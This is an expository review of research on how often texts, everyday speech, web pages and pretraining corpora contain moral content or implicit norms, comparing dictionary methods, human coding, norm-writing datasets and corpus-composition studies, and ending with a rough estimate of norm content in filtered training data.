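For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), Becker, Sommer and colleagues compiled a dictionary of about 3,000 words that can signal morality and searched seven kinds of German text for passages containing at least one of them. The sources included parliamentary debates, letters to the editor, court reports and Wikipedia discussion pages. Annotators then decided whether each of the 11,503 passages was moralizing, which the researchers define as invoking a moral value to support a demand.

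Only 18 percent of the passages in the portions of the corpus intended for training and developing programs were moralizing. Two passages from the paper illustrate the difference. A dictionary would find the phrase "child poverty" in both, but only the first is moralizing. Its writer accuses a mayor of ignoring child poverty while paying for prestige projects, and calls for politicians to answer for such choices. The second reports that researchers collected data on child poverty and on how politicians discuss it.

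The other 82 percent of matches can still include moral judgments, because Becker and colleagues use a narrow definition that excludes, for example, calling a murder cruel without demanding anything. The 18 percent figure also depended on how carefully people read. Three experts reread the passages in the test portion that annotators had first classed as neutral, and after their corrections 45 percent of that portion was classed as moralizing.

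More experienced annotators also marked more passages as moralizing. Of 150 passages, three experts marked 38 percent on average, while two student assistants marked 23 or 24 percent. Five language models marked 59 percent, and the researchers found that the models relied heavily on surface cues such as moral words. A high number of moral words is still some evidence that a passage is moralizing. Among passages that nearly all the people and models agreed were moralizing, 90 percent contained at least five moral words, compared with 25 percent of those they agreed were neutral.

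Much of the moral content in the corpus is implicit, even though the texts are full of moral words. In 47 percent of the moralizing passages, the writer didn't state the demand, as when a writer observes that women still earn less than men and leaves readers to infer that employers should pay them equally. The corpus can't be used to estimate how many norms a dictionary misses, because passages were included only if they matched a dictionary.

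### What word counts are good for

A dictionary with many errors can still be useful for comparing texts if the errors are about the same in each text. Wheeler and colleagues used 304 terms from the MFD to track moral language in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They took word frequencies from Google Books, a collection of about half a trillion English words. For each year, they expressed each term's frequency as a percentage of its frequency in its peak year, then averaged these percentages across the terms in each category.

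General moral words such as "good", "bad" and "evil" declined steeply until about 1980 and then recovered sharply, and words for purity did much the same. Words for loyalty to a group rose throughout the century. Authority words peaked in the late 1960s, and words about harm and care rose after 1980. The fairness words didn't rise and fall together, so the researchers could conclude little about fairness.

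Wheeler and colleagues measured every term against its own peak, so their curves show when moral words became more or less common but not what share of the text they made up. Word frequencies also cannot separate a change in moral concern from a change in what a word means or in which books libraries kept. Finding out how often people express moral concerns requires reading or listening to a sample of what they say.

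### How often people talk about morality

Trager and colleagues describe moral language as rare, citing *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, by Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023). Atari's team compared people's beliefs about their own conversations with recordings of real ones.

They first asked 581 Americans how much of their daily talk touched on morality. They asked in four ways, including a slider and a pie chart, and the answers averaged 21.5 percent across the four. The typical answer was somewhat lower, because a minority of very high estimates pulled the averages up. On the slider version, people estimated that they talked less about morality than about food, but more than twice as much about morality as about fashion.

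For the second study, the team used recordings of 542 people in the United States. All had worn an Electronically Activated Recorder, an app that records a short piece of nearby sound several times an hour. The participants were healthy adults taking part in a meditation study, women with breast cancer and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and adults aged 65 to 90. The recordings yielded 50,961 transcribed snippets of talk. At least three trained students read each snippet and marked whether it had moral content.

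They found such content in 4.7 percent of the snippets, or roughly 2,400. Snippets expressing one of the five foundations made up 3.9 percent of the total, and the other 0.8 percent contained only thin moral terms.

The third study covered 111,886 private Facebook posts. That was too many to read, so the researchers had people label about 7,000 posts and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier marked 2.2 percent of all the posts as moral. It had no category for thin morality, so the 2.2 percent should be compared with the 3.9 percent figure from the recordings.

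All of these numbers are well below the best-known earlier estimate. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2014) contacted people repeatedly over several days and asked whether they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. People reported one in 28.9 percent of episodes (15.3 percent moral, 13.6 percent immoral). Atari's team suspect that repeated questions about morality lead people to notice and report more of it. That is plausible, but the studies also measured different things. Hofmann's participants could report a kindness that nobody mentioned aloud, which a recorder would miss. If both sets of figures are roughly right, people encounter far more conduct that they consider moral or immoral than they talk about.

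### Is the rarity only a matter of vocabulary?

Atari's team had people read every snippet from the recordings rather than search them with a dictionary. A dictionary would miss implicit norms, but people can recognize loyalty, for example, in a sports fan's vow to stand by a losing team. The low figure therefore can't result simply from a search for the wrong words.

How far Atari's coders went beyond explicit words depends on their instructions. They used a guide that Joe Hoover and colleagues had written for labeling tweets, with thin morality as an added category. Trager and colleagues later revised this guide for Reddit and directly told coders to look for implicit expressions, so Atari's coders may not have had that exact instruction. There is some evidence that Hoover's project also counted implicit cases. Trager and colleagues reproduce one of its tweets, a plea to watch out for frightened,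 lost and injured pets, and class it under care although it contains no word like "kind" or "cruel".

The versions of the guide differ in places. Coders using the older version had labeled a news tweet about a protest as non-moral, even though it quoted the chant "No justice, no peace". Trager and colleagues reclassified it as an expression of proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. Using a different version could therefore raise or lower the total somewhat.

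The Facebook figure is more closely tied to explicit vocabulary. The team expected moral posts to be rare, so they picked half of the posts for labeling at random and the other half from posts whose overall wording most resembled the words in the MFD. A classifier trained on that mixture gets many examples of moral posts with overt moral language and fewer without it, so it may learn to rely on that language and miss moral posts that lack it, which would lower the 2.2 percent figure. But the mixture probably also contained a higher share of moral posts than Facebook does, which could make the classifier label too many posts as moral. The net effect is hard to predict.

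Moral posts in the Facebook study were rare even by human judgment. The people who labeled the 7,000 posts called more than 95 percent of them non-moral, although the sample had been selected to contain more moral posts. The posts also came from users of a website about moral psychology, who are probably at least as interested in morality as the average person.

The share of moral content varies a good deal with the setting. Trager and colleagues selected half of their Reddit comments in much the same way, and their coders classed 63 percent of all the comments as non-moral. That share was 34 percent in "Am I the Asshole", where strangers judge people's conduct, and 86 percent in a forum devoted to nostalgia.

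### The length of a snippet

*Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015) used the same kind of recorder and apparently some of the same recordings of couples coping with cancer. Each recording lasted 30 to 50 seconds, so a coder may hear someone say "and then he just left" without learning whom he left or what he had promised.

Length also affects the arithmetic. Atari's team asked people what share of their conversations touched on morality, but they measured the share of snippets that did. Suppose that each snippet has a 4.7 percent chance of being moral, independently of the others. A conversation as long as five snippets, or about three to four minutes, would then contain at least one moral moment with probability

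1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵ ≈ 0.21

That is almost exactly what people estimated. The true figure for a conversation of that length would be lower, because the calculation assumes that moral remarks are independent, when one usually leads to more. Longer conversations would raise the figure. At least part of the gap between 21.5 and 4.7 percent probably comes from comparing conversations with fragments, and people may know their own habits better than the study suggests.

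The percentage of passages counted as moral likewise depends on how long the passages are. A researcher could correctly find that a small percentage of a novel's sentences are moral and that all of its chapters are.

### How much the coders agreed

Atari's team report agreement between coders with a statistic called PABAK, which can look more reassuring than it is. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of cases on which two coders give the same answer. The overall figure for the recordings was 0.80, so two coders agreed about 90 percent of the time. But coders can agree often by chance when nearly everything is non-moral. Two people who each marked a random 5 percent of the snippets as moral would also agree about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

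If three people coded each snippet and the majority decided, the figure can be used to estimate how often the coders were divided. When three coders split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so a 10 percent rate of disagreement between pairs means the coders split on about 15 percent of the snippets. Only 4.7 percent of all snippets were classed as moral, so on at least 10 percent, one coder saw moral content and the other two did not. By this estimate, at least one trained coder saw moral content in 15 to 20 percent of the snippets.

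Some of those lone votes were probably slips or overinterpretation. Others may have come from a coder who noticed a norm that the other two missed or thought too slight to mark. A majority vote discards all of them, so 4.7 percent is best read as the share of talk whose moral content is plain enough for most readers to agree on. The expert rereading of the German passages suggests that some of the remaining talk would also be judged moral if it were reread.

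Agreement was even lower on the Facebook posts, at 0.59, and Atari's team advises caution. The same calculation implies that coders disagreed on about three posts in ten. This uncertainty carries over to any classifier trained on such labels. Trager and colleagues trained the same type of model, BERT, on their Reddit labels and measured it by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a program misses moral texts or wrongly flags others as moral. The model scored 0.62 for care but only 0.37 for proportionality.

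### Thanks, sympathy and apologies

Atari's team excluded transcripts of fewer than three words before labeling, so a snippet in which a participant said only "Thank you" or "Sorry" never reached a coder. The guide that Trager and colleagues published does not exclude gratitude or sympathy. Its examples of moral speech include a person who is happy that someone is taking care of their mother, classed under care. A coder might still pass over routine thanks, because someone who says thank you for the salt is not usually expressing a moral concern.

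Bollich and colleagues counted such behavior deliberately. Their 186 participants produced 19,063 recordings with audible speech, and three coders looked for 14 kinds of everyday moral behavior in each recording in which the participant spoke. The researchers chose behaviors that were common, audible and either helpful or hurtful to other people. For some of these behaviors, the table gives the average share of a participant's recordings that contained each one and the coders' reliability, where 1 is perfect.

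| Behavior | Share of recordings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Offering help or support | 16.2% | 0.51 |
| Complaining or whining | 7.8% | 0.74 |
| Showing sympathy or concern | 6.1% | 0.69 |
| Criticizing | 4.6% | 0.78 |
| Showing affection | 4.2% | 0.95 |
| Showing gratitude | 3.2% | 0.93 |
| Apologizing | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| Blaming | 0.8% | 0.49 |

Help alone appeared in about one recording in six, more than three times the share that Atari's coders marked as moral for any reason. Since the studies used the same recording method and similar participants, most of the difference must come from the coders' instructions. One of Bollich's examples of helping is "Can I carry that for you?", which contains no moral term and expresses no moral judgment but follows a norm of helpfulness.

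The figure for help is also among the least reliable in the table, perhaps because helping is hard to distinguish from ordinary cooperation. Coders agreed much better about affection, thanks and apologies, which have recognizable phrases. Thanks and apologies together appeared in at most 4.8 percent of recordings, about the same percentage that Atari's coders judged moral in total. Some of the 14 categories stretch the idea of morality. Bollich and colleagues included sarcasm, bragging and pessimism, but doubting that a medicine will work, for example, doesn't obviously wrong anyone.

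Individuals differed widely. One participant expressed gratitude in 17.5 percent of her recordings, while 16 people never did. Both studies used American participants recruited for earlier projects, many of whom were ill, recently separated or learning to meditate, so neither average describes people in general.

The shop's apology for a late order would count as moral behavior under Bollich's scheme, but might not under the guide that Atari's coders used. Coders using either one would miss a person who silently waits for others to sit down, because the recorder captures only sound.

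## Asking readers and models to state the norm

In the recordings of everyday talk, coders decided whether each snippet was moral and said yes to 4.7 percent. Other researchers have asked people, and more recently language models, to state the norm or value that a text implies, and they get an answer for almost every text. The two groups of researchers studied different texts, but much of the difference in their results comes from asking different questions.

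### Writing down the rule behind a situation

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents 292,000 "rules of thumb" that paid crowd workers wrote for 104,000 one-sentence situations, with one to five rules for each. A rule of thumb combines a judgment with an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am."

About 62,000 of the situations were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, "Am I the Asshole" and one for confessions. Another 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and 30,000 were sentences from very short stories about everyday life. Workers were instructed to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and apply to other situations.

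The paper lists four rules for "Punching a friend who stole from me": injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. None of these rules appears in the phrase, but most readers would recognize at least the first two.

The rules for blander sentences are less convincing. One story sentence reads, "They weren't sure either so he started asking friends." Workers wrote that people should give friends advice when they ask for it, which fits well enough. They also wrote that it's OK to be scared when you don't know what to do, although nobody in the sentence is scared.

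The rules can also be one-sided. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), a study of how Reddit users judge one another, reused the situations from "Am I the Asshole". Many of these situations had only a few rules, which in most cases supported only one side of the dispute. The researchers had to create rules for the other side by replacing judgment words with their opposites.

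*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) went in the other direction, from norm to text. It contains 12,000 short stories by crowd workers, who were each offered three norms from Social Chemistry 101 and chose one to write about. Each story has a person with a goal, one action that follows the norm, one that breaks it, and a consequence for each. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour or lets her run free, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian. The instructions told workers to avoid morally charged words, such as "steal" and "assaulted", when describing the actions.

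The researchers knew which norm each writer had started from, so they could test whether a reader could work it out. They trained language models to state the norm after seeing both actions. Human judges found the models' answers relevant in 71 percent of cases, and in 74 percent when the models also saw the consequences. A relevant norm may not be the one the writer started from, so these figures may overstate how often the models recovered it.

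A program given both an action and its consequence correctly classified whether the action was moral 98 to 99 percent of the time, because writers tended to give good conduct good results. Emelin and colleagues suggest that this is mostly true in real life as well, which seems too optimistic.

For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave workers only a setting and a behavior, and the workers described circumstances in which the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. This produced 155,000 norms. For example, people don't expect a dentist, or a patient who is still checking in, to spit at the dentist's office. A customer in a café may drink coffee, but a barista on duty may not.

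NormBank shows how much a norm can depend on facts that a sentence leaves out. The woman who waits until the others have found their seats may be a considerate guest, or she may be an usher doing her job.

Ziems and colleagues considered the task too creative for the usual measures of agreement, so they had other people evaluate a sample of the entries. The evaluators judged 73 percent to be normative but only about half to be fully correct. Some disagreements came from differences in background. One worker marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at their New Year, while another, unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. The label "expected" also covered both what duty requires and what people are very likely to do, so the collection mixes norms with habits.

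### Drawing lessons from longer texts

In *Story Morals* (2024), David Hobson, Andrew Piper and two colleagues used language models to draw morals from narratives. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) cites this work as evidence that models can write plausible morals for English texts, and extends the task to readers from many countries.

Researchers chose one novel from each of 14 countries and took a Wikipedia plot summary of each, a few hundred words long. They translated every summary into the main languages of all 14 countries, then had three people read each version and write its central lesson. This gave them 588 morals, each by a different reader. For a Dutch detective novel, the answers included "Even an old hand can make a mistake", "Selflessness means a lot" and "Not all truths are always good to reveal." The first is an observation about life and sets no standard of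 conduct, so even people who are asked for a moral don't always supply a norm.

Wu and Piper then had two models check each moral for ten broad values, such as benevolence, security and power, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9 percent of the human-written morals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in 4.8 percent of the same morals. The share of morals that seemed to fall outside the theory therefore depended heavily on which model checked them.

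In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a model extract rules of thumb from Chinese texts, including posts from the question-and-answer site Zhihu and articles from the newspaper People's Daily. They first removed texts unrelated to a list of values based on China's official "core socialist values". The remaining 232,572 passages yielded 190,678 rules after filtering. They then added rules from Social Chemistry 101 and a similar English-language collection. After further checks, the final collection has 257,609 rules.

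Two people independently reviewed each of 36,000 rules that the model had written. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.85 (kappa, where 1 is perfect). But two people can agree that a rule is relevant and complete even if they would have drawn different rules from the original article.

Researchers have also applied the method to dialogue. NormSage, a system by Fung and colleagues (2022), prompts a model to find required or conventional behavior in conversations and then check its own answers, according to Ziems and colleagues.

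### Values in conversations with an assistant

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, studied people's conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, in *Values in the Wild*. They sampled 700,000 conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgment rather than mainly facts. They then had a model list the values in each conversation, or answer "none".

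They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. The model listed values that the assistant's replies either stated or showed without stating, and it found none in 1.4 percent of conversations. To protect users' privacy, it listed only the values that users stated explicitly, and it found none in 54.9 percent of conversations.

The paper illustrates the method with a conversation from a public collection. A user wants a shorter product title for some artificial desserts, and the assistant writes one. The model listed four values the assistant had shown: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When the researchers asked only for values the assistant had stated, the model returned "none".

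The gap between 1.4 and 54.9 percent can't be due to the question alone, because one figure describes the assistant and the other describes users. Another result allows a fairer comparison because it covers the same users and conversations. To classify how the assistant responded to users' values, the researchers had the model consider values that a user "expresses or strongly implies". By that standard, 64.3 percent of conversations contained users' values, compared with 45.1 percent when only explicit statements counted. Including implied values raised the figure by about two-fifths, though this is a rough estimate because the instructions also differed in other ways.

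Many of the values in the study are not moral in the ordinary sense. The assistant's most common values were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 percent of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9 percent. Practical and intellectual values, such as efficiency and analytical rigor, made up more than half of all mentions.

The values the assistant stated outright were more often ethical or intellectual, such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty. It stated values more often when it resisted or redirected a request than when it simply helped. People may behave similarly if, as experiments by Willemsen and colleagues suggest, there is little reason to praise conduct that only meets expectations.

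Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations and accepted the lists of the assistant's values in 98.8 percent of cases. But they were checking the model's answers, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The reviewers also had trouble deciding whose values a text expressed. If the assistant writes a prayer at a user's request, for example, it's unclear whether the devotion in the prayer is also the assistant's.

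### Why the question changes the count

Asking what norm a text implies assumes that it implies one, and a worker paid to write rules will usually write some. In Social Chemistry 101, workers could skip a situation by labeling it unclear, sexual or disturbing, but those labels didn't cover a clear sentence that implied no norm. The coders who listened to everyday talk could answer "non-moral", and did so for most snippets.

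Answers to the coders' question also depend on who is answering. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) analyzed labels for 35,108 tweets, each labeled by several trained annotators who could answer "non-moral". Each moral foundation was marked as present in 9 to 20 percent of the annotations, and agreement was low to moderate. Adding a component that learned each annotator's habits raised a classifier's average F1 score for predicting individual labels from 0.63 to 0.73. Labels therefore partly reflect the annotator's own outlook, and this influence is probably larger when readers write a norm in their own words.

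Models are sensitive to wording too. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of having a model label Reddit comments by moral foundation. Asking about all five foundations in one request produced labels closer to human ones than asking about each separately, with F1 scores 0.03 to 0.25 higher.

The two questions also differ in what they count. Forbes and colleagues had workers sort the finished rules into four overlapping categories, each with an example:

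- Morality or ethics: it's wrong to turn your back on friends who need your help.
- Social norms: it's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost.
- Advice: it's good to take medicine that your doctor prescribes.
- "It is what it is": it's nice to be tall.

Only the first is clearly what coders of moral passages look for. The handshake is a matter of etiquette, the medicine is a matter of prudence, and being tall isn't conduct. Rules of all four kinds count toward the 292,000.

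Forbes and colleagues also chose texts that were likely to involve norms. They used confessions and advice columns, which are full of conflict, and story sentences that probably mentioned two people. A random sample of web text would include weather reports and parts lists, which workers would find harder to write rules for.

The norms may still be real. The rule about giving friends advice when they ask may help make the story about the man and his friends easy to follow, even though a coder looking for moral judgments would pass over it. But if readers can state a norm for almost any text about people, their ability to state one for a particular text is weak evidence about that text.

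### Separating the text's norm from the reader's

Four controls could help separate what a text conveys from what a reader adds. Researchers can allow the answer "none", compare independent readers, include readers from other cultures, and test each norm against texts other than the one it was written for. No study in the table used all four.

| Study | "None" allowed | Independent readers | Other cultures | Shuffled texts |
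|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes and colleagues | Only for unclear or disturbing situations | Rated finished rules | No, almost all long-term US residents | Yes |
| Ziems and colleagues | No | Judged finished entries | No, US workers | No |
| Wu and Piper | No | Three for each version of a story | Yes, 14 countries | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Unrelated texts removed first | Two for each reviewed rule | Chinese readers compared Chinese and English-language rules | No |
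| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Checked the model's lists | No | No |

Allowing the answer "none" helps only if the question is narrow enough for people or models to use it. The model in the study of Claude could always answer "none", but rarely did when any normative consideration counted. When only values stated by a user counted, it answered "none" for more than half of the conversations.

Shuffling norms among texts tests whether each norm is specific to its text. Forbes and colleagues paired situations with rules chosen at random and had people rate the rules' relevance from 1 to 3. The random rules averaged about 1.2, while rules their best model wrote for the situation averaged about 2.8. Wu and Piper had readers choose between morals for five of the novels, and the readers strongly preferred those written for the story to those taken from another.

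Both results show that readers don't accept just any norm for any text. But readers could reject a rule about weddings for a situation about smoking just because the topics differ. A stricter test would shuffle norms among texts on the same topic, for example by pairing the rule against blaming others with a story about a brother who shares the last slice.

Neutral texts would provide another check. Researchers could replace the sentence about the seats with "She waited until the kettle had boiled." Readers asked for the norm might well write that it's good to be patient. To use invented figures, if 80 percent of readers named a norm for the original sentence and 50 percent named one for the kettle sentence, only the difference of 30 points could reasonably be attributed to what the original says about other people. A study that reported only the 80 percent wouldn't show how many readers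 named a norm just because they were asked for one.

The evidence is mixed on whether culture affects the morals readers draw from stories. Wu and Piper used programs that score how similar two sentences are in meaning, with 1 for identical sentences. Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages averaged 0.42, and sharing a language raised the score by only about 0.01. Readers also slightly preferred morals by people from their own country and language group. These results suggest that culture had little effect on the morals, but a study with three readers per version and one novel per country could easily miss an effect.

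In the Chinese study, Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect. They picked sensitive subjects, such as surrogacy, firearms and suicide, on which a rule in their Chinese collection conflicted with an English-language rule. Five Chinese readers chose the response based on the Chinese rule in 87.5 to 98.2 percent of cases. Culture may matter much more for disputed subjects than for the plot of an ordinary novel.

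Using a model as the only reader can hide disagreement among people, whose answers may vary more than the model's. GPT-4o's morals for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for people's. For the Dutch detective novel, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages, while the human readers wrote about mistakes, selflessness and secrets. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones, so a model may be good at finding a lesson that many people will accept.

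For some stories, researchers can compare readers' answers with the moral the writer intended. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022) contains Chinese and English stories together with their morals. But people wrote these stories to teach a lesson, so identifying their morals wouldn't show that readers can find the norm in a refund note.

### The four passages again

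If asked for rules of thumb, readers could write several for each of the four invented passages. For Tom, who took the last slice and blamed the dog, they might write that it's wrong to blame others for what you did, that you should ask before taking the last slice, and that you should keep food away from pets. At the average rate in Social Chemistry 101, the four passages would yield about 11 rules.

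The table applies five definitions of moral content to the passages. The answers are estimates of how a reasonable coder would apply each one.

| What counts as moral content | Tom | Guests | Late order | Seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word that evaluates morally | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| A moral judgment or emotion that the author expresses | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No | 0–2 |
| An implied rule of morality in the narrow sense | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | 1–2 |
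| An implied rule of morality or etiquette | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | 3–4 |
| Any implied standard, including prudence and good service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The share of passages with moral content thus rises from 0 to 100 percent without any change to the text.

If researchers added the controls, the sentence about Tom would probably do best and the one about the seats worst. Independent readers would probably agree on the rule against blaming others and would be unlikely to offer it for a story in which Tom shares the slice. For the seats example, many might suggest patience, which fits the kettle example just as well.

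## How much everyday text training corpora hold

The number of norms in a language model's pretraining corpus depends on what kinds of text the corpus contains and how often each kind contains a norm. Family letters, for example, would contain far more norms than datasheets under most definitions. Researchers have measured the mix of text fairly well, but no published study appears to have measured how often norms appear in each kind of text in a pretraining corpus, so any estimate of the total has to combine figures from different sources.

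### Sorting web pages by format and topic

Most pretraining text now comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that aren't labeled by content. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and removed junk and duplicates, which left 200 billion. Labeling all of that with a large language model would have cost too much, so they trained two small classifiers, first on a million labels from a smaller language model and then on 80,000 from Llama-3.1-405B.

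The classifiers imitate the large model well. On held-out pages where the large model was at least 75 percent confident, they assigned the same topic 93.5 percent of the time and the same format 91.8 percent of the time. Agreement was lowest for one format, at 80.5 percent. These figures exclude the 21 percent of pages where the large model was less confident about the format, and the classifiers presumably made more errors on those pages.

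They also measure agreement with a model, and people often disagree about such labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formats as one of 12 kinds of label for a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens. Six people labeled sample pages for format, subject, depth of reasoning and educational level. Agreement between pairs of people, averaged over these four, was only 0.38 to 0.54 (kappa), and each person agreed more with language models than with the other people. The shares below are therefore approximate, especially the small ones.

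| Format | What it includes | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | An individual's experiences and opinions | 22.9% |
| Comment sections | Discussion forums, Reddit threads, comments under articles | 8.3% |
| Tutorials | Recipes, do-it-yourself instructions, online lessons | 3.6% |
| Creative writing | Short stories, chapters of novels, poems, song lyrics | 1.9% |
| User reviews | Reviews on sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor | 1.9% |
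| Customer support | Troubleshooting guides and similar pages | 0.8% |
| Q&A forums | Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange | 0.8% |

Together these seven formats make up 40.2 percent of the corpus. Much of the rest consists of product pages (11.5 percent), news articles (9.0 percent) and pages that mainly list other pages (7.9 percent).

The "customer support" category has a misleading name. It covers help pages that organizations write for the public, not their exchanges with customers. The shop's apology for a late order would normally be in a private email, which a web crawler can't reach. It might still get into the corpus if an annoyed customer quoted it in a review, probably along with an opinion of the shop.

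By topic, religion accounts for 4.8 percent of tokens, and social life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, accounts for another 4.8 percent. These shares can't be added to the ones in the table, because a blog post about a wedding counts as both a blog and social life. They also miss some of what people write about how to treat one another, because WebOrganizer gives each page only its most prominent topic and puts particular social activities under their own headings. A quarrel between teammates, for example, would probably count as sports.

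*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) offers some evidence that moral language is spread widely through training data. Researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for text that matched the wording of the model's moral reasoning. The matches came from a broad mix of websites and were not concentrated in works of moral theory. The paper cautions that a match doesn't show that a page shaped the model's judgment. A search for shared wording would also miss a story that conveys the same norm in other words.

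### Stories outside the fiction category

If stories teach norms, the 1.9 percent figure for creative writing understates the supply of relevant text, because people also tell stories in blogs and forums. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, for 12 features of narrative, including conflict, emotion, a sense of place, and how far the passage presents events through someone's eyes. Personal blogs, comment sections, user reviews and creative writing all scored high on that last feature. Tutorials scored high for concrete language but low on most other features.

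Across the whole sample, features concerning people's inner lives and conflicts scored, on average, near the bottom of a five-point scale. The researchers had deliberately favored narrative passages, so a random sample of Dolma would presumably score even lower. The passages were only three sentences long, though, and a reader may need more than that to learn what someone wants or fears.

This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of implicit norms in a pretraining corpus, though it is still not very close to one. A passage can be full of fear and conflict, such as an account of a storm at sea, without conveying any standard of conduct, while "Serve your guests before yourself" conveys one without any narrative. Johnson and colleagues also found that passages varied almost as much within a typical format as across the whole sample, so the fact that a page is a blog is a poor guide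 to how much of a story it contains.

Books add more fiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, recount that OpenAI trained its first GPT model on about 7,000 novels. Later developers added far more text of other kinds. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner, who reported in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a larger collection of about 746,000 works of fiction and 1.9 million of nonfiction, so 28 percent were fiction.

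Those are shares of books, and books are only part of a training corpus. If books supplied 5 percent of the tokens and a third of that was fiction, fiction from books would make up about 1.7 percent of the corpus. Adding the creative writing from the web would bring the total to about 3.5 percent. Fiction would therefore be a small part of the corpus even with a large library included, unless the developer gave books much more weight.

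### What quality filters keep

Developers usually score the web pages they collect with a quality filter and train only on those with the highest scores. FineWeb-Edu's filter gives higher scores to pages that resemble those a language model rated as educational. The filter from DCLM, an open project for comparing training data, gives higher scores to text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

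Wettig and colleagues used each filter to select the best 30 billion of their 200 billion tokens, then compared the results with the original mix.

| Type of text | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
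| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| All seven formats | 40.2% | 30.6% | 53.0% |
| Religion (topic) | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Social life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

FineWeb-Edu shifts the corpus from people's accounts of their own lives toward explanations of subjects. It raises the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6 to 15.2 percent and of academic writing from 2.7 to 9.7 percent. The rise in religion may come from pages that explain scripture or doctrine like a lesson. If so, the filter probably increases the ratio of stated to unstated morality, although nobody has checked.

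Filtering reduced the absolute amount of text even in categories whose share grew. FineWeb-Edu kept about 400 million of the original corpus's roughly 9.6 billion tokens on social life, or 4 percent, and about 25 percent of the text on religion. The DCLM filter nearly tripled the share of creative writing but still discarded more than half of it, because it discarded 85 percent of the corpus overall. For a developer who can make up for such losses by collecting more web pages, the shares matter more than the amounts.

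The best mix also depends on the tests a developer cares about. Wettig and colleagues predicted which mix of topics would do best on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The predicted mix cut social life to 0.1 percent for MMLU and raised it to 6.1 percent for HellaSwag. Neither test was designed to measure knowledge of norms, so a developer who tunes a corpus for either one changes its norm content by accident.

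*Olmix* (2026) uses WebOrganizer's topics to search for training mixes that give good results on 52 tests of mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) breaks down a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens by type and source, with entries for synthetic mathematics and synthetic reasoning. Essential-Web's labels include subject, format and technical correctness. None of these breakdowns sorts text by the norms it carries.

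### A rough estimate

In principle, the calculation is simple:

norm content = sum over all text types of (share of the corpus × rate at which that type carries norms)

Researchers have published the shares but not a rate for each type, so the estimate below applies a single rate to all seven everyday formats and counts everything else as zero. The low rate is 4.7 percent, the share of recorded snippets of talk that coders for Atari and colleagues judged to be moral. The high rate, 90 percent, is an assumption, chosen because people can usually supply a norm when researchers ask for one, as the workers hired by Forbes and colleagues did for everyday situations.

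At the low rate, personal blogs contribute 22.9 × 0.047, or about 1.1 percentage points, and creative writing contributes less than 0.1. Adding the other formats gives the totals in the table.

| Corpus | Share of everyday formats | Total at the low rate | Total at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 40.2% | 1.9% | 36% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 30.6% | 1.4% | 28% |
| DCLM filter | 53.0% | 2.5% | 48% |

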